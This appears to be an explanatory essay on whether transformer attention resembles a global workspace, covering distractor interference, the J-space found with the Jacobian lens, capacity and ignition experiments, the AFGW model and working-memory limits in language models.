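Losing the competition is also less final in a transformer than in the attentional blink, where the second target fades if it cannot reach the central stage in time. The vectors at Lena's "4" remain unchanged after a head has favoured the "9". A head in the next layer can still attend to them, and so can the same head when the model produces its next token. A model that writes out its reasoning has many such chances. If it has to answer immediately, it has only the remaining layers, so a loss in a late layer may decide the answer even though the 4 is still available.

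The model selects more strictly when it writes a token, because only one token enters the text at each step. If it writes "and 9 more make 33", the alternative "so Lena has 24" does not appear. This resembles a bottleneck more than attention does, but it restricts only the text. Later positions can still read the vectors from which the model chose the token, including any support they contained for the alternative.

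### What attention shares with a workspace

Attention most resembles competition for a workspace in that selection depends on what the model is doing. A sentence about pens should attract little attention if the question is about pencils and a lot if it is about pens. A head's query also comes from a vector that earlier layers have changed, so what the model has taken in so far influences what it selects next. Workspace theorists similarly hold that the current contents of the workspace help determine what enters it.

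A head's output also becomes widely readable. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe attention heads as compressing information into parts of the residual stream that are "globally available" to later layers. They add that this holds only within a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces one token.

Within a forward pass, information travels only towards later layers. If layer 20 computes that the pens are irrelevant, layer 5 cannot use that conclusion at the same position. It cannot use it at the next position either, because attention in each layer reads what earlier positions held at that same layer. The conclusion can reach layer 5 only if the model writes it in its output, which it then processes as input. Workspace theory, by contrast, holds that broadcast information in the brain returns to the processors that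 supplied it.

### Is there a bottleneck?

The most influential attempt to apply workspace theory to AI is *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long. The report derives indicators from leading theories of consciousness and checks whether AI systems have them (Simon and Long, 2023, *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*). Its indicators for workspace theory are specialised systems that can run in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, broadcast to all of those systems, and attention that depends on the current state, so that the workspace can query one system after another.

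Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, quote the explanation of the second indicator from the report by Butlin, Long and their colleagues. The workspace must have less capacity than the systems that feed it have combined. This bottleneck forces the system to select what enters and to learn compact representations that different parts can use. Butlin, Long and their colleagues contrast this arrangement with pairwise interaction, in which parts communicate directly, as in transformers.

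According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the report concluded that language models such as GPT-3 lack most features of a workspace. It found that the Perceiver, an architecture that passes its input through a smaller set of vectors, comes closer but lacks some of the indicators. He and Wu cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers replaced pairwise communication between parts of a neural network with a limited shared workspace and reported better performance on several tasks, including predicting the next word.

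Whether the residual stream is a bottleneck by this definition depends on what counts as a specialised system. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 heads that produce 128 numbers each, or 4,096 in total, which is the length of the residual stream at one position. The heads of a single layer could therefore all write to the stream without competing for space. If the specialised systems are instead the heads of all 32 layers, their combined output is 32 times the length of the stream. The definition does not specify which heads to count, and the number of values in a vector is only a rough guide to how many ideas it can hold.

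Some philosophers doubt that the bottleneck is essential. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers accepts that standard language models do not seem to have a global workspace. But he suggests that human brains need a limited workspace to avoid overload, while an AI system with greater capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without one. If he is right, the lack of competition in a transformer would be evidence against a human-like workspace but not against general access to information.

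In a later article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin and Long's group uses its indicators to adjust the probability that a system is conscious, and does not treat them as a pass/fail test either. A missing bottleneck lowers that probability only to the extent that one accepts the theory behind that indicator.

### Adding a competition from outside

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree with Chalmers that a workspace need not be small. They imagine that a person's working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and argue that this person would still be conscious, and of more things. They therefore drop the size limit but still require representations to compete for entry through a bottleneck. The outcome must depend on both the strength of the candidates and the state of the workspace. The remaining conditions are that the system has parallel modules, and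 that the workspace maintains and manipulates what enters and broadcasts the results to enough of the modules. They intend these as conditions for experience and take it as uncontroversial that a system meeting them would have access consciousness.

They apply the conditions to language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act. Their example is a simulated town from 2023 in which each character has a memory stream, a text file of its observations, beliefs and plans. They do not think these characters meet the conditions, because everything enters the memory stream without competition. A retrieval function limits which memories reach the language model, but they regard this as only "an information bottleneck of sorts".

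Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then describe how to add the missing competition. One module would hold perceptions, another beliefs, and a third desires and plans. At regular intervals, a function would choose the 10 most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that scored highest for importance, recency and relevance to the situation. Only these 50 items could enter the workspace. They argue that such an agent would be easy to build with existing technology and would be conscious if workspace theory is true.

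A distractor could then exclude a fact in the strict sense. Suppose the agent was solving Lena's problem and had room for one more item. If the sentence about the brother's pens filled that space, the language model would receive no information about the number of boxes, however well its attention worked. In an ordinary prompt, the model receives both sentences, and they compete only for attention weight.

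But the competition in this design happens in the program around the language model, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave the model itself unchanged. Their argument shows that people could use a transformer to build a system with a workspace bottleneck, but not that attention inside the transformer already provides one.

Tait (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, rates each of six markers as absent, weak, partial or strong in both kinds of system. The table gives the ratings for a transformer on its own and for the agent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose.

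| Marker | Requirement | Transformer alone | Proposed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global availability | Several processes can write to and read from a shared state | Partial | Strong |
| Concurrency | Processes can use that state without waiting for one another | Partial | Strong |
| Selection | A mechanism admits some contents and suppresses the others | Partial | Strong |
| Capacity limit | Admitting one content excludes others | Weak | Strong |
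| Persistence | Contents survive distraction and change in a controlled way | Absent | Strong |
| Goals | A goal state shapes selection and action | Absent | Strong |

Tait treats the residual stream as the best candidate for a shared state and attention as approximate selection. Selection is only partial because attention is "distributed and soft" and no coordinator suppresses the losing contents. The capacity limit is weak because nothing in a standard transformer restricts the stream to a certain number of items. Truncating an overlong prompt would not count as such a limit, since it does not select contents by importance. Rereading earlier text does not count as persistence, although a transformer uses it to recover a fact it has passed over.

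These ratings come from published descriptions of how the models work, not from tests of what happens inside them. Tait has high confidence in the weak rating for capacity in three of the four model families, but low confidence in the partial rating for selection in all four. The agent's ratings are even weaker evidence about real systems, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini designed the agent to meet the theory's conditions and described it without building it.

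### The architectural objection

In September 2026, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, argued more bluntly in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that attention involves "no genuine competition" for a limited resource. A transformer computes the relevance of all tokens in parallel in a single pass, and they found no bottleneck that forces it to select. They also found no process that shifts attention over time and no model of attention that could help control it.

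Part of this objection is too strong. Computing weights in parallel does not prevent competition, because each weight depends on every score. In the worked example, hard distractors reduce the target's weight from 0.33 to 0.08 without changing the target. Attention also changes from layer to layer and from token to token, and what the model has already read affects where attention goes next. But the architecture does lack a single limited place for which all the contents have to compete.

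Chandaria and colleagues themselves qualify the objection. They note that a model's organisation cannot be inferred from its architecture alone, and they cite the J-space findings as evidence that a trained transformer can develop limited shared representations. Later in the paper they call the missing competition an "architectural worry", which is more accurate than calling it proof that competition is absent. Every head computes its query from the same residual stream, so training could teach many heads to favour the same content even though the design doesn't require it.

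Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, suggest how to tell whether a model has a unified stream of accessible information. If it does, shared mechanisms should control what enters the stream, and everything currently in it should influence those mechanisms. If independent mechanisms make different pieces of information accessible, the model has only a collection of accessible representations. Attention heads could fit either description. Gao and colleagues measured competition within retrieval heads, but did not measure whether a passage that lost there also lost in heads that serve other purposes.

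### What ordinary attention predicts

Some predictions of workspace theory hold for any transformer because of softmax. Raising a distractor's score lowers the weight on the needed fact, and lowering the score restores that weight. A trade-off between two passages, or recovery when a distractor loses its influence, is therefore not specific to a workspace. Even a model with one head and one layer would show both in its attention weights.

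The two accounts differ more in how interference begins. A workspace with room for several items should lose needed facts only once it is full. In the formula for attention, the target loses weight as soon as the first hard distractor appears, and there is no later point at which capacity runs out. The accuracy results do not yet distinguish between the two accounts, because the smallest addition in the long prompts was about ten passages and its effect was too small to measure reliably.

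Softmax attention and a workspace also differ in what happens to the losing fact. Softmax gradually reduces the fact's weight in one head and has no direct effect on other heads. A workspace should exclude the fact from many uses at once. If a model could not use the number of boxes in its calculation, it should also be unable to report that number or compare it with another. Testing this requires following one fact through several tasks while a distractor competes with it, because the weights of a single head cannot show whether the fact is excluded from other uses.

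## Do language models contain a workspace of limited capacity?

Training could produce one shared place in a transformer where all its contents compete, although nothing in the design requires it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, presents evidence that training does this. They found a small set of representations in Claude models, which they called the J-space, that many parts of the network can use. If the J-space holds only a few things at once, a distractor could displace a fact the model needs.

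### How the Jacobian lens works

Psychologists usually judge what people are conscious of by what those people can report. The researchers applied this idea to models by looking for internal representations that a model is disposed to put into words at some point, even if not immediately. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which works in three steps.

First, they take the vector at one layer and one position, and calculate how a tiny change to it would alter the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. Mathematicians call the table of these effects a Jacobian matrix. Second, they average the matrices over all positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer:

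J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer vector at the same or a later position t′. Third, they use the matrix to translate any vector h from that layer into words:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h))

W is the fixed matrix the model uses to turn its last vector into token scores, and norm applies the model's usual rescaling to the vector. The result is a list of words ranked by how strongly the vector disposes the model to output them.

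Averaging over many texts separates a representation's general effect on a model's output from its effect in one particular text. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "yes" if a story mentions pencils. Strengthening the representation of pencils makes "yes" more likely in that text but not in most others, so the link to "yes" largely disappears from the average, while the general tendency to make the model output "pencils" remains.

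The lens also gives each word its own direction in the residual stream. The J-space is the set of vectors made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The same numbers in the residual stream also carry everything else the model represents, so the J-space is not a separate store. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, readable content appears about a third of the way through the layers. In the last few layers, the lens mostly gives the next token.

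### Does the model use what the lens finds?

To test whether the words that appear in the lens affect the model's answer, the researchers swapped one word's direction for another's. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 problems of this kind, swaps in Sonnet 4.5 produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

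One representation can also serve several purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as we would expect if different processes read the same content. However, while 42 of 48 swaps between countries gave the predicted answer, none of 48 swaps between number words did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that the lens misses.

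Another experiment shows the difference between information that is encoded and information that has been accessed. To break lines of text at a consistent width, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing such a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage. Replacing the forties with the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke lines.

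The model therefore used the count for an automatic task without bringing it into the J-space, and brought it in when a question required it. In Chalmers's sense, the count was available before the model accessed it. So a model may be able to use a fact even when that fact is absent from the J-space.

### How much fits at once?

The researchers measured the size of the J-space in several ways, and the results look inconsistent until one sees what each of them counts.

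| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Word directions active at one position and layer | About 25 |
| Share of the variation in the model's vectors that they explain | Never more than 10% |
| Unrelated words from a list, counted across all workspace layers | About 6 |
| Unrelated words from a list, counted at one layer | 1 or 2 |
| Words from a list on one theme, counted across all workspace layers | Nearly all 80 |

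The researchers got the figure of 25 by rebuilding each vector from more and more word directions until adding another helped less than adding a random direction would. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as a few dozen concepts. That is probably an overestimate, because several directions often represent one idea. For example, after the model read only "shark", the lens also gave "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

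The list experiment is a better guide to how many separate items fit. Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words, and the researchers applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed about the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out as new ones arrived.

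When the words shared a category, nearly the whole list appeared in the lens after the first few items, including words that the model had not read yet and so could not have been remembering. The researchers conclude that the model represents the category, which makes many of its members appear together. When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals. Within a category, words stayed long after the model had read them, so the animals disappeared because the subject changed, not simply because time had passed.

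The counting method could account for part of this pattern. Only 25 words can be in the top 25 at one layer, so a word can drop out because others overtook it, even if its own representation is as strong as before. The researchers found similar patterns with other cut-offs, but changing the cut-off can't distinguish a word that was outranked from one that was suppressed. To do that, they would need to track the strength of each word's representation as new words arrive.

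Content that leaves the J-space may still be available, because attention can return to the earlier words. The limit therefore applies to what the model is working with at one position, while its access to the text has no comparable limit.

Displacement by a change of subject also explains the word-problem results rather poorly. In GSM-IC, sentences on the topic of the problem did more harm than unrelated ones. If a change of subject caused the harm, the sentence about Jeanne's neighbour and the bus station should displace the information about the fairground tickets more than another sentence about the fairground would.

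### Two tasks at once

If a workspace is limited, doing one thing in it should interfere with doing another, as happens when people try to respond to two signals in quick succession. The Anthropic researchers tested this by asking the model to copy a sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", while concentrating on two other things. These were either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. Neither of the two things appeared in the output, so the researchers used the lens to look for them at the words the model was copying.

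They found the tokens at which one of the two tasks appeared among the top 10 words in the lens, then checked how often the other task was also in the top 10 at those tokens. For comparison, they used prompts that gave each instruction on its own to calculate how often both tasks would appear together by chance.

| | Two concepts | A concept and a computed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the second task shared a token with the first | 0.46 | 0.09 |
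| Rate expected from the separate prompts | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as expected, so holding one did little to exclude the other. In one example, words for citrus fruits and farm animals alternated in the ranking at the "ook" of "crookedly". A concept and a computed answer appeared at the same token less than a third as often as expected. In an example of this, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on", as if the model were alternating between the two tasks.

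Alternating between the calculation and the concept moderately reduced performance. The computed answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when the model only had to calculate, and in 72% when it also had to hold a concept. The drop was smaller for the concepts.

This is the most direct evidence so far that contents in a language model exclude one another, but it does not fit a simple limit on the number of items, because both versions involved two items and only one produced exclusion. The calculation may need more room because it passes through the intermediate value 9 before reaching 7. Two concepts would not fill a space with room for six unrelated words, so the first version was unlikely to show a limit of that size.

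The experiment also measured whether the answer appeared in the lens, not whether the model could give it. A model that had dropped 7 from the J-space at every token of the copied sentence might still have answered correctly if asked. To connect this result with distractor interference, researchers would have to show that excluding the answer from the J-space causes wrong answers.

### Does content enter all at once?

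The researchers tested for ignition, the all-or-none entry into the workspace that workspace theory predicts, by giving the model ambiguous words. They made these by mixing the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, and put them into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

In the early layers, the model's vectors changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, where readable content begins, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold. When the mixtures were most evenly balanced, the vectors split into two groups, one for each country, with few in between. The split developed earlier in the J-space than in the rest of the vector, which eventually split too.

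This looks like ignition, but it differs from the human experiments in two important ways. A person can respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, whereas here the variation came from different sentences and pairs of countries. The competitors were also two readings of a single word, and only one could be right. In Lena's problem, the 4 and the 9 are separate words, and a model can represent both without contradiction. The test shows that the model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input, which is different from choosing between two clear facts. The researchers say it is unclear whether competition for the J-space resembles ignition in the brain.

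### "Ignore it" and "don't think about it"

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Claude models show a similar effect, depending on how the instruction is worded. The researchers again asked models to copy an unrelated sentence. They also told the models to concentrate on something, told them not to think about it, told them it was irrelevant, or merely mentioned it, using several wordings for each kind of instruction.

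For concepts and short calculations, mentioning the target brought it into the J-space in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it made this only slightly more frequent. When the model was told not to think about the target, it appeared about as often as when it was only mentioned. Calling the target irrelevant made it appear much less often than a mention did in every model, but it still sometimes appeared. A third task, counting the characters in a line, did not follow this pattern.

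Any distractor is at least a mention, so we should expect irrelevant sentences to enter the J-space quite easily. The experiment also suggests that models can keep something out if they treat it as irrelevant, but the researchers named what to ignore in these prompts. With a general instruction to ignore irrelevant information, like the one that modestly improved results on GSM-IC, the model must work out which sentences are irrelevant.

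A distractor in the J-space does not always do harm. In another experiment, the researchers described a trip that obviously took place in France without naming the country, and asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed "France" from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but when it was supposed to avoid France, it was about five times as likely to say it as it was without the removal. The model seems to need a representation of the forbidden answer to avoid it. Similarly, a model might need to represent the brother's pens to leave them out of the sum.

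### Reasoning with the J-space removed

The Anthropic researchers tested which tasks depend on the J-space by removing the 10 most active word directions at every position, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so that the removal would affect its reasoning and not its ability to produce text.

Even the strongest version had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text or copying an answer from a passage. Scores on problems that required an unstated intermediate step, such as the one about the spider, fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Summaries, translations and analogies became clearly worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact.

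The arithmetic result is the most relevant here because it comes from GSM8K, the dataset on which both GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp are based. Removing the J-space harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that a model can write down intermediate results instead of holding them internally. If they are right, limited J-space capacity should matter most when a model answers immediately. In many of the word-problem tests, models could write out their working and performance still fell sharply, so a full J-space is a less likely explanation for those losses.

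Zhu and colleagues found that irrelevant documents greatly reduced a model's accuracy on factual questions, even though one of the documents contained the answer. If copying an answer from a passage hardly depends on the J-space, as the removal experiment suggests, at least some distractor interference probably arises elsewhere. But the comparison is indirect, because the two studies used different models and the removal experiment did not add distractors.

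### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Two leading workspace theorists, Dehaene and Naccache, have commented on these findings in detail. Their commentary is not independent of the Anthropic study, because they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, who supervised it, and the researchers ran some of their experiments in response. Dehaene also used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of the commentary.

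They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They see several features of a workspace in it: the model can report its contents, many processes can use them, and deliberate reasoning depends on them while routine tasks do not. They find it especially interesting that the J-space emerged from training without anyone designing it.

Their main reservation is that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". Entry into the workspace should be all-or-nothing and depend on whether other contents already fill its capacity, although a content may vary in intensity once it is inside. They suggest showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If ignition occurs, the J-space representation should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily. They also suggest looking for interference between two tasks.

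Dehaene and Naccache wrote their first draft before the results with ambiguous words and paired tasks were available. They accept that these results point to a system of limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble those of people. They describe the arithmetic result as a moderate loss of performance, which slightly overstates it, since the researchers measured the answer's presence in the lens rather than the model's performance.

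They also think that 25 concepts would be too many for a human-like bottleneck. They suggest that the J-space may instead hold a single "state of mind", because so many of the active words overlap in meaning. If so, counting items would be the wrong way to predict interference. The number of boxes and the number of pencils in each could belong to one state, and interference would depend on whether the brother's pens join that state or replace it.

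The model lacks the feedback loops that sustain the human workspace, but they think its successive layers and its ability to reread its own output may partly make up for this.

One experiment that grew out of the exchange comes close to testing distraction. Lindsey suggested giving the model sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of distractor words in between. For example, a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made it harder for the model to complete sequences with longer gaps, but not those in which the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps carry information past irrelevant material. However, the experiment varied the gap and removed the whole J-space, so it does not show that the distractors displaced the first word.

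### Selection in models that see images

Huang and Wang, at Imperial College London and University College London, partly replicated the Claude findings, although they did not measure capacity. They adapted the Jacobian lens to models that take in both images and text, and mainly used Qwen3-VL-8B, whose weights are public.

The researchers chose 100 photographs that each contained at least three objects, and asked the model one question about each of three objects in the photograph. The questions identified the object by its colour, its position or its relation to something else, without naming it. For each question, they compared how highly the lens ranked the three objects' names just before the model answered. They counted a photograph as a success at a given layer only if the right name ranked highest of the three for all three questions.

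The success rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle layers. It rose much less when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so the model was not just guessing from the wording. The question therefore determines which of several visible objects becomes most prominent, much as a person's attention helps determine what enters the workspace.

In the only example with a distractor, the image showed a blue cup and a yellow book. The model answered "cup" both when asked directly and when told to ignore the book and name the other object. Telling it to ignore the book made "book" much less prominent in the middle layers. This agrees with what the Anthropic researchers found when they called something irrelevant, but one image is not much evidence.

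When one object ranks first, the others can still influence the model. Huynh and colleagues found that a similar model could nearly always identify the relevant image among six, yet still gave wrong answers because of the other images. The photographs would be clearer evidence of competition if strengthening one object in the middle layers made the model less able to use another.

Huang and Wang's other experiments support the suspicion that 25 overstates the number of ideas. They showed the model national flags, asked for the capital, and replaced the model's internal representation of one country with another's. When they represented each country with about eight directions, taken from various forms of its name, they changed fewer than half of the answers. When they used only five directions, chosen to match the model's own vectors as closely as possible, they changed nearly all of them.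 Those five can include directions for associated words, such as "maple" for Canada, so a single concept may take up several of the 25 places.

### Broadcast without competition

Competition and broadcast are separate functions, and a system might have one without the other, although accounts of the workspace usually include both. He and Wu provide evidence for this with AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with only 6.9 million parameters that they built around a workspace.

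AFGW has four modules. One can read only facts about who holds which object, such as that Jeff has the football. Another can read only facts about where people are. The remaining two have no facts and only compete for the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two kinds of fact, and the workspace is the only route between modules. In each of four rounds, every module writes a message. The model assigns weights to the four messages and to a fifth option, sending nothing, then broadcasts the weighted mixture to all the modules.

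Either module could have worked out a correct answer. The first might send "Jeff", leaving the second to look up where Jeff is, or it might send the answer itself. He and Wu distinguished these possibilities by replacing the message with one from another story. The original story places Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The other story gives the football to Bill and puts him in the kitchen. The second module will output "room" if it ignores the new message and "kitchen" if it passes on the other story's answer. It will output "hospital" only if it combines "Bill" with the original story's facts.

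The model gave this combined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both kinds of fact, but barely affected accuracy on questions that needed only one. AFGW therefore broadcasts information that other modules use in their own calculations.

In a further variant, He and Wu fixed all five weights at one fifth, so that no message could gain weight at another's expense. The modules still used the broadcast in the same way. At least in this model, then, modules could use broadcast information without competition between messages. If the same is true of larger models, finding no interference would not show that a model lacks general access to its information.

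The result is narrow because only two of the four modules had facts to contribute. Mixing their messages equally did little harm, but a system with hundreds of sources might need to select among them to keep the mixture readable. He and Wu leave tests of capacity limits and ignition to future work.

He and Wu also found that a model can contain a workspace and hardly use it. In another of their models, one module could read all the facts. The model learned to answer every question, but when they switched off the broadcast, it still got 2,017 of 2,048 right. They therefore want direct evidence that a workspace is used, and name the J-space as a natural candidate for their test. The swaps in Claude already provide some of this evidence. Replacing "France" with "China" gave a different correct answer to each question, so later parts of the model must have combined the new country with stored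 information about it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies adds an irrelevant sentence to a word problem and tracks the J-space as the model gets the answer wrong, so it is unknown whether a needed fact leaves the J-space when a distractor enters. The distraction experiments recorded wrong answers but did not measure the J-space, and the paired-task experiment, which found exclusion, recorded no wrong answers.

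Lena's pencils would be a poor choice for such an experiment. The failed swaps between number words suggest that the lens represents small numbers badly. When the Anthropic researchers examined how Sonnet 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the lens, and changing either one changed the answer. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space. It might also multiply Lena's boxes by her pencils without either number entering the J-space, and then the absence of a 4 from the lens would not be informative.

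The lens also lists concepts without showing how they are connected. A readout with "nine", "pens" and "brother" would not show whether the model had connected the nine pens with the brother or was about to assign them to Lena. Questions like the one about the spider would work better, because the lens reliably finds the unstated step and the model depends on that step. Researchers could add a sentence about another animal, check whether "spider" weakens as the other animal strengthens, and then test whether restoring "spider" also restores the answer.

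## Does distraction follow a capacity limit or a learned assumption of relevance?

A distractor could mislead a language model because the model can work with only a limited amount of information at once, or because training has taught it that every fact in a question matters. Nobody has tracked the J-space while a distractor causes a wrong answer, so most of the evidence for either explanation comes from what makes interference worse and what reduces it.

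If the cause is limited capacity, interference should grow as the model has more to process, and shrink when it can write down intermediate steps. Training should do little to remove it, although a model might learn to use the same capacity more efficiently. If the cause is an assumption of relevance, most errors should be intrusions, because the model uses the extra fact. The wording of the question should matter a lot, and training on problems with unneeded facts should help, since the assumption came from training.

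An increase in errors with the number of distractors is weak evidence for a capacity limit. Suppose a model has no such limit but has a 5% chance of wrongly using each distractor, independently of the others. It would avoid using any distractor 95% of the time when there is one, but only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵) when there are 15. It would be better evidence for a limit if accuracy also fell when the model had to handle more *needed* items.

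### Reporting the latest value

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models on a task in which old information competes with new. For example, a patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, and the model has to give the latest reading. In the main experiment, the prompt contained 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each category had between 3 and 400 successive values, mixed in with those of the other categories. The model had to report the last value in every category, so the earlier values were distractors.

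Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy fell most slowly in the largest models. Models in the next size group started with perfect scores, but with 400 updates per category all except one scored close to zero. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one, but as the number of updates grew, they came from much earlier in the list. At the highest update counts, models often gave words that had never appeared.

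Wang and Sun found that instructions hardly helped. They inserted a line late in the list telling the model to forget all previous updates to a category. With 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and the errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. When asked to state where the answer would be before giving it, the models correctly answered that it would be at the end, but their accuracy didn't improve. Misjudged relevance can't easily explain these errors, because the models could identify where the relevant value was and still report another.

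Wang and Sun got much better results by adding a fake exchange to the prompt, in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant gave them, and then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45 before the change. The old values were all still in the prompt, so the amount of text cannot have caused the whole loss, and whether the text looked like one task or two also mattered.

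The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from an experiment that varied only how many categories the model had to track and kept the number of updates the same. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it tracked two categories, but it was right less than 5% of the time when it tracked all 46. The old values were no more numerous or tempting, so a mistaken assumption about them does not explain the difference.

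Wang and Sun also made each value longer by joining several words together. With ten words per value, every model scored below 40%. They compare this with the way people remember fewer long words than short ones. A simpler explanation is that longer values give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model has to get every word right and gets each one right 90% of the time, it will reproduce all ten only 35% of the time.

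### Is "working memory" the right name?

Wang and Sun conclude that models have a working memory bottleneck, a single limited resource that all these kinds of load use up. In psychology, working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and manipulate, usually after it is out of sight, but in this task the whole list stays in the prompt. A person with the list on paper could find the last blood pressure reading however many came before it. Wang and Sun's comparison with people relies on earlier memory experiments, in which recall levelled off as old information accumulated.

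Ordinary attention could produce much of the decline without any store that fills up. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes Wang and Sun's result to the fact that attention has no way to inhibit outdated entries selectively, so they drown out the current one by sheer numbers. A simple version of this can be worked out with the softmax function. If a category has *n* old values, and each has an attention score Δ below that of the current value, then the weight on the current value is

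w = 1 / (1 + n × exp(−Δ))

If exp(Δ) is 30, the current value gets 30 times as much weight as any one old value. Its weight is then 0.94 with 2 old values, 0.50 with 30, and 0.07 with 399. Plotted against the logarithm of *n*, the weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight for most of its length, much like the accuracy that Wang and Sun measured.

This calculation assumes that accuracy follows attention weight, which it does only loosely in other experiments with long prompts. The calculation also does not explain why tracking more categories in the same text is harder. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some number of updates, which differed between models, and then suddenly dropped to near zero. The calculation does not explain this either, but a store that fills up would behave this way, so Wang and Sun's interpretation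 has some support.

However, whatever the limit is, it does not behave much like human memory. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models, old information disrupted memory for new information more than new information disrupted memory for old. People learning pairs of words usually show the reverse.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave written versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models. On average, the models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But they repeated three digits *backwards* correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. If the limit were on the number of items, three digits should be easier than nine in any order. Hou and colleagues say that these scores do not measure capacity, because the digits remain visible to the model. Wang and Sun also use the term "resistance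 to interference", which describes what their task measures without implying that models have a memory like ours.

### Load theory

The psychologist Nilli Lavie developed load theory from the 1990s onwards to explain why people sometimes ignore distractors easily and sometimes can't. According to the theory, whether limited capacity makes people more distractible depends on what the main task demands.

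When a task is hard to perceive, such as finding one letter among many similar ones, it uses up a person's perceptual capacity. An irrelevant letter nearby then interferes less, because little capacity is left to process it. Distractors interfere more when the task burdens working memory, because someone who is trying to remember a string of digits is less able to keep in mind what they should be attending to.

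Something similar to the perceptual effect could occur in a transformer, because each additional needed item with a high attention score reduces the distractor's attention weight. To test the theory on a model, researchers would have to vary both the distractor and the load in the same experiment and check whether the distractor reduces accuracy more when the load is high. A search found no study that did this.

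*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) is the closest study. It tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained several short problems, of which the model had to answer only one. In some versions, the model also had to do a second task. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers to the main problem.

| Main problem | No second task | Remember three words | Count a keyword | Do arithmetic |
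|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problem | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Chain of linked facts | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Analogy | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

Having to remember three words did not affect models' performance on the maths problems, perhaps because the words were in the prompt and the models did not have to hold them in memory. Counting and arithmetic reduced performance somewhat. But every version contained distractors, so the results cannot show whether the second task made models more distractible or just made the prompt harder.

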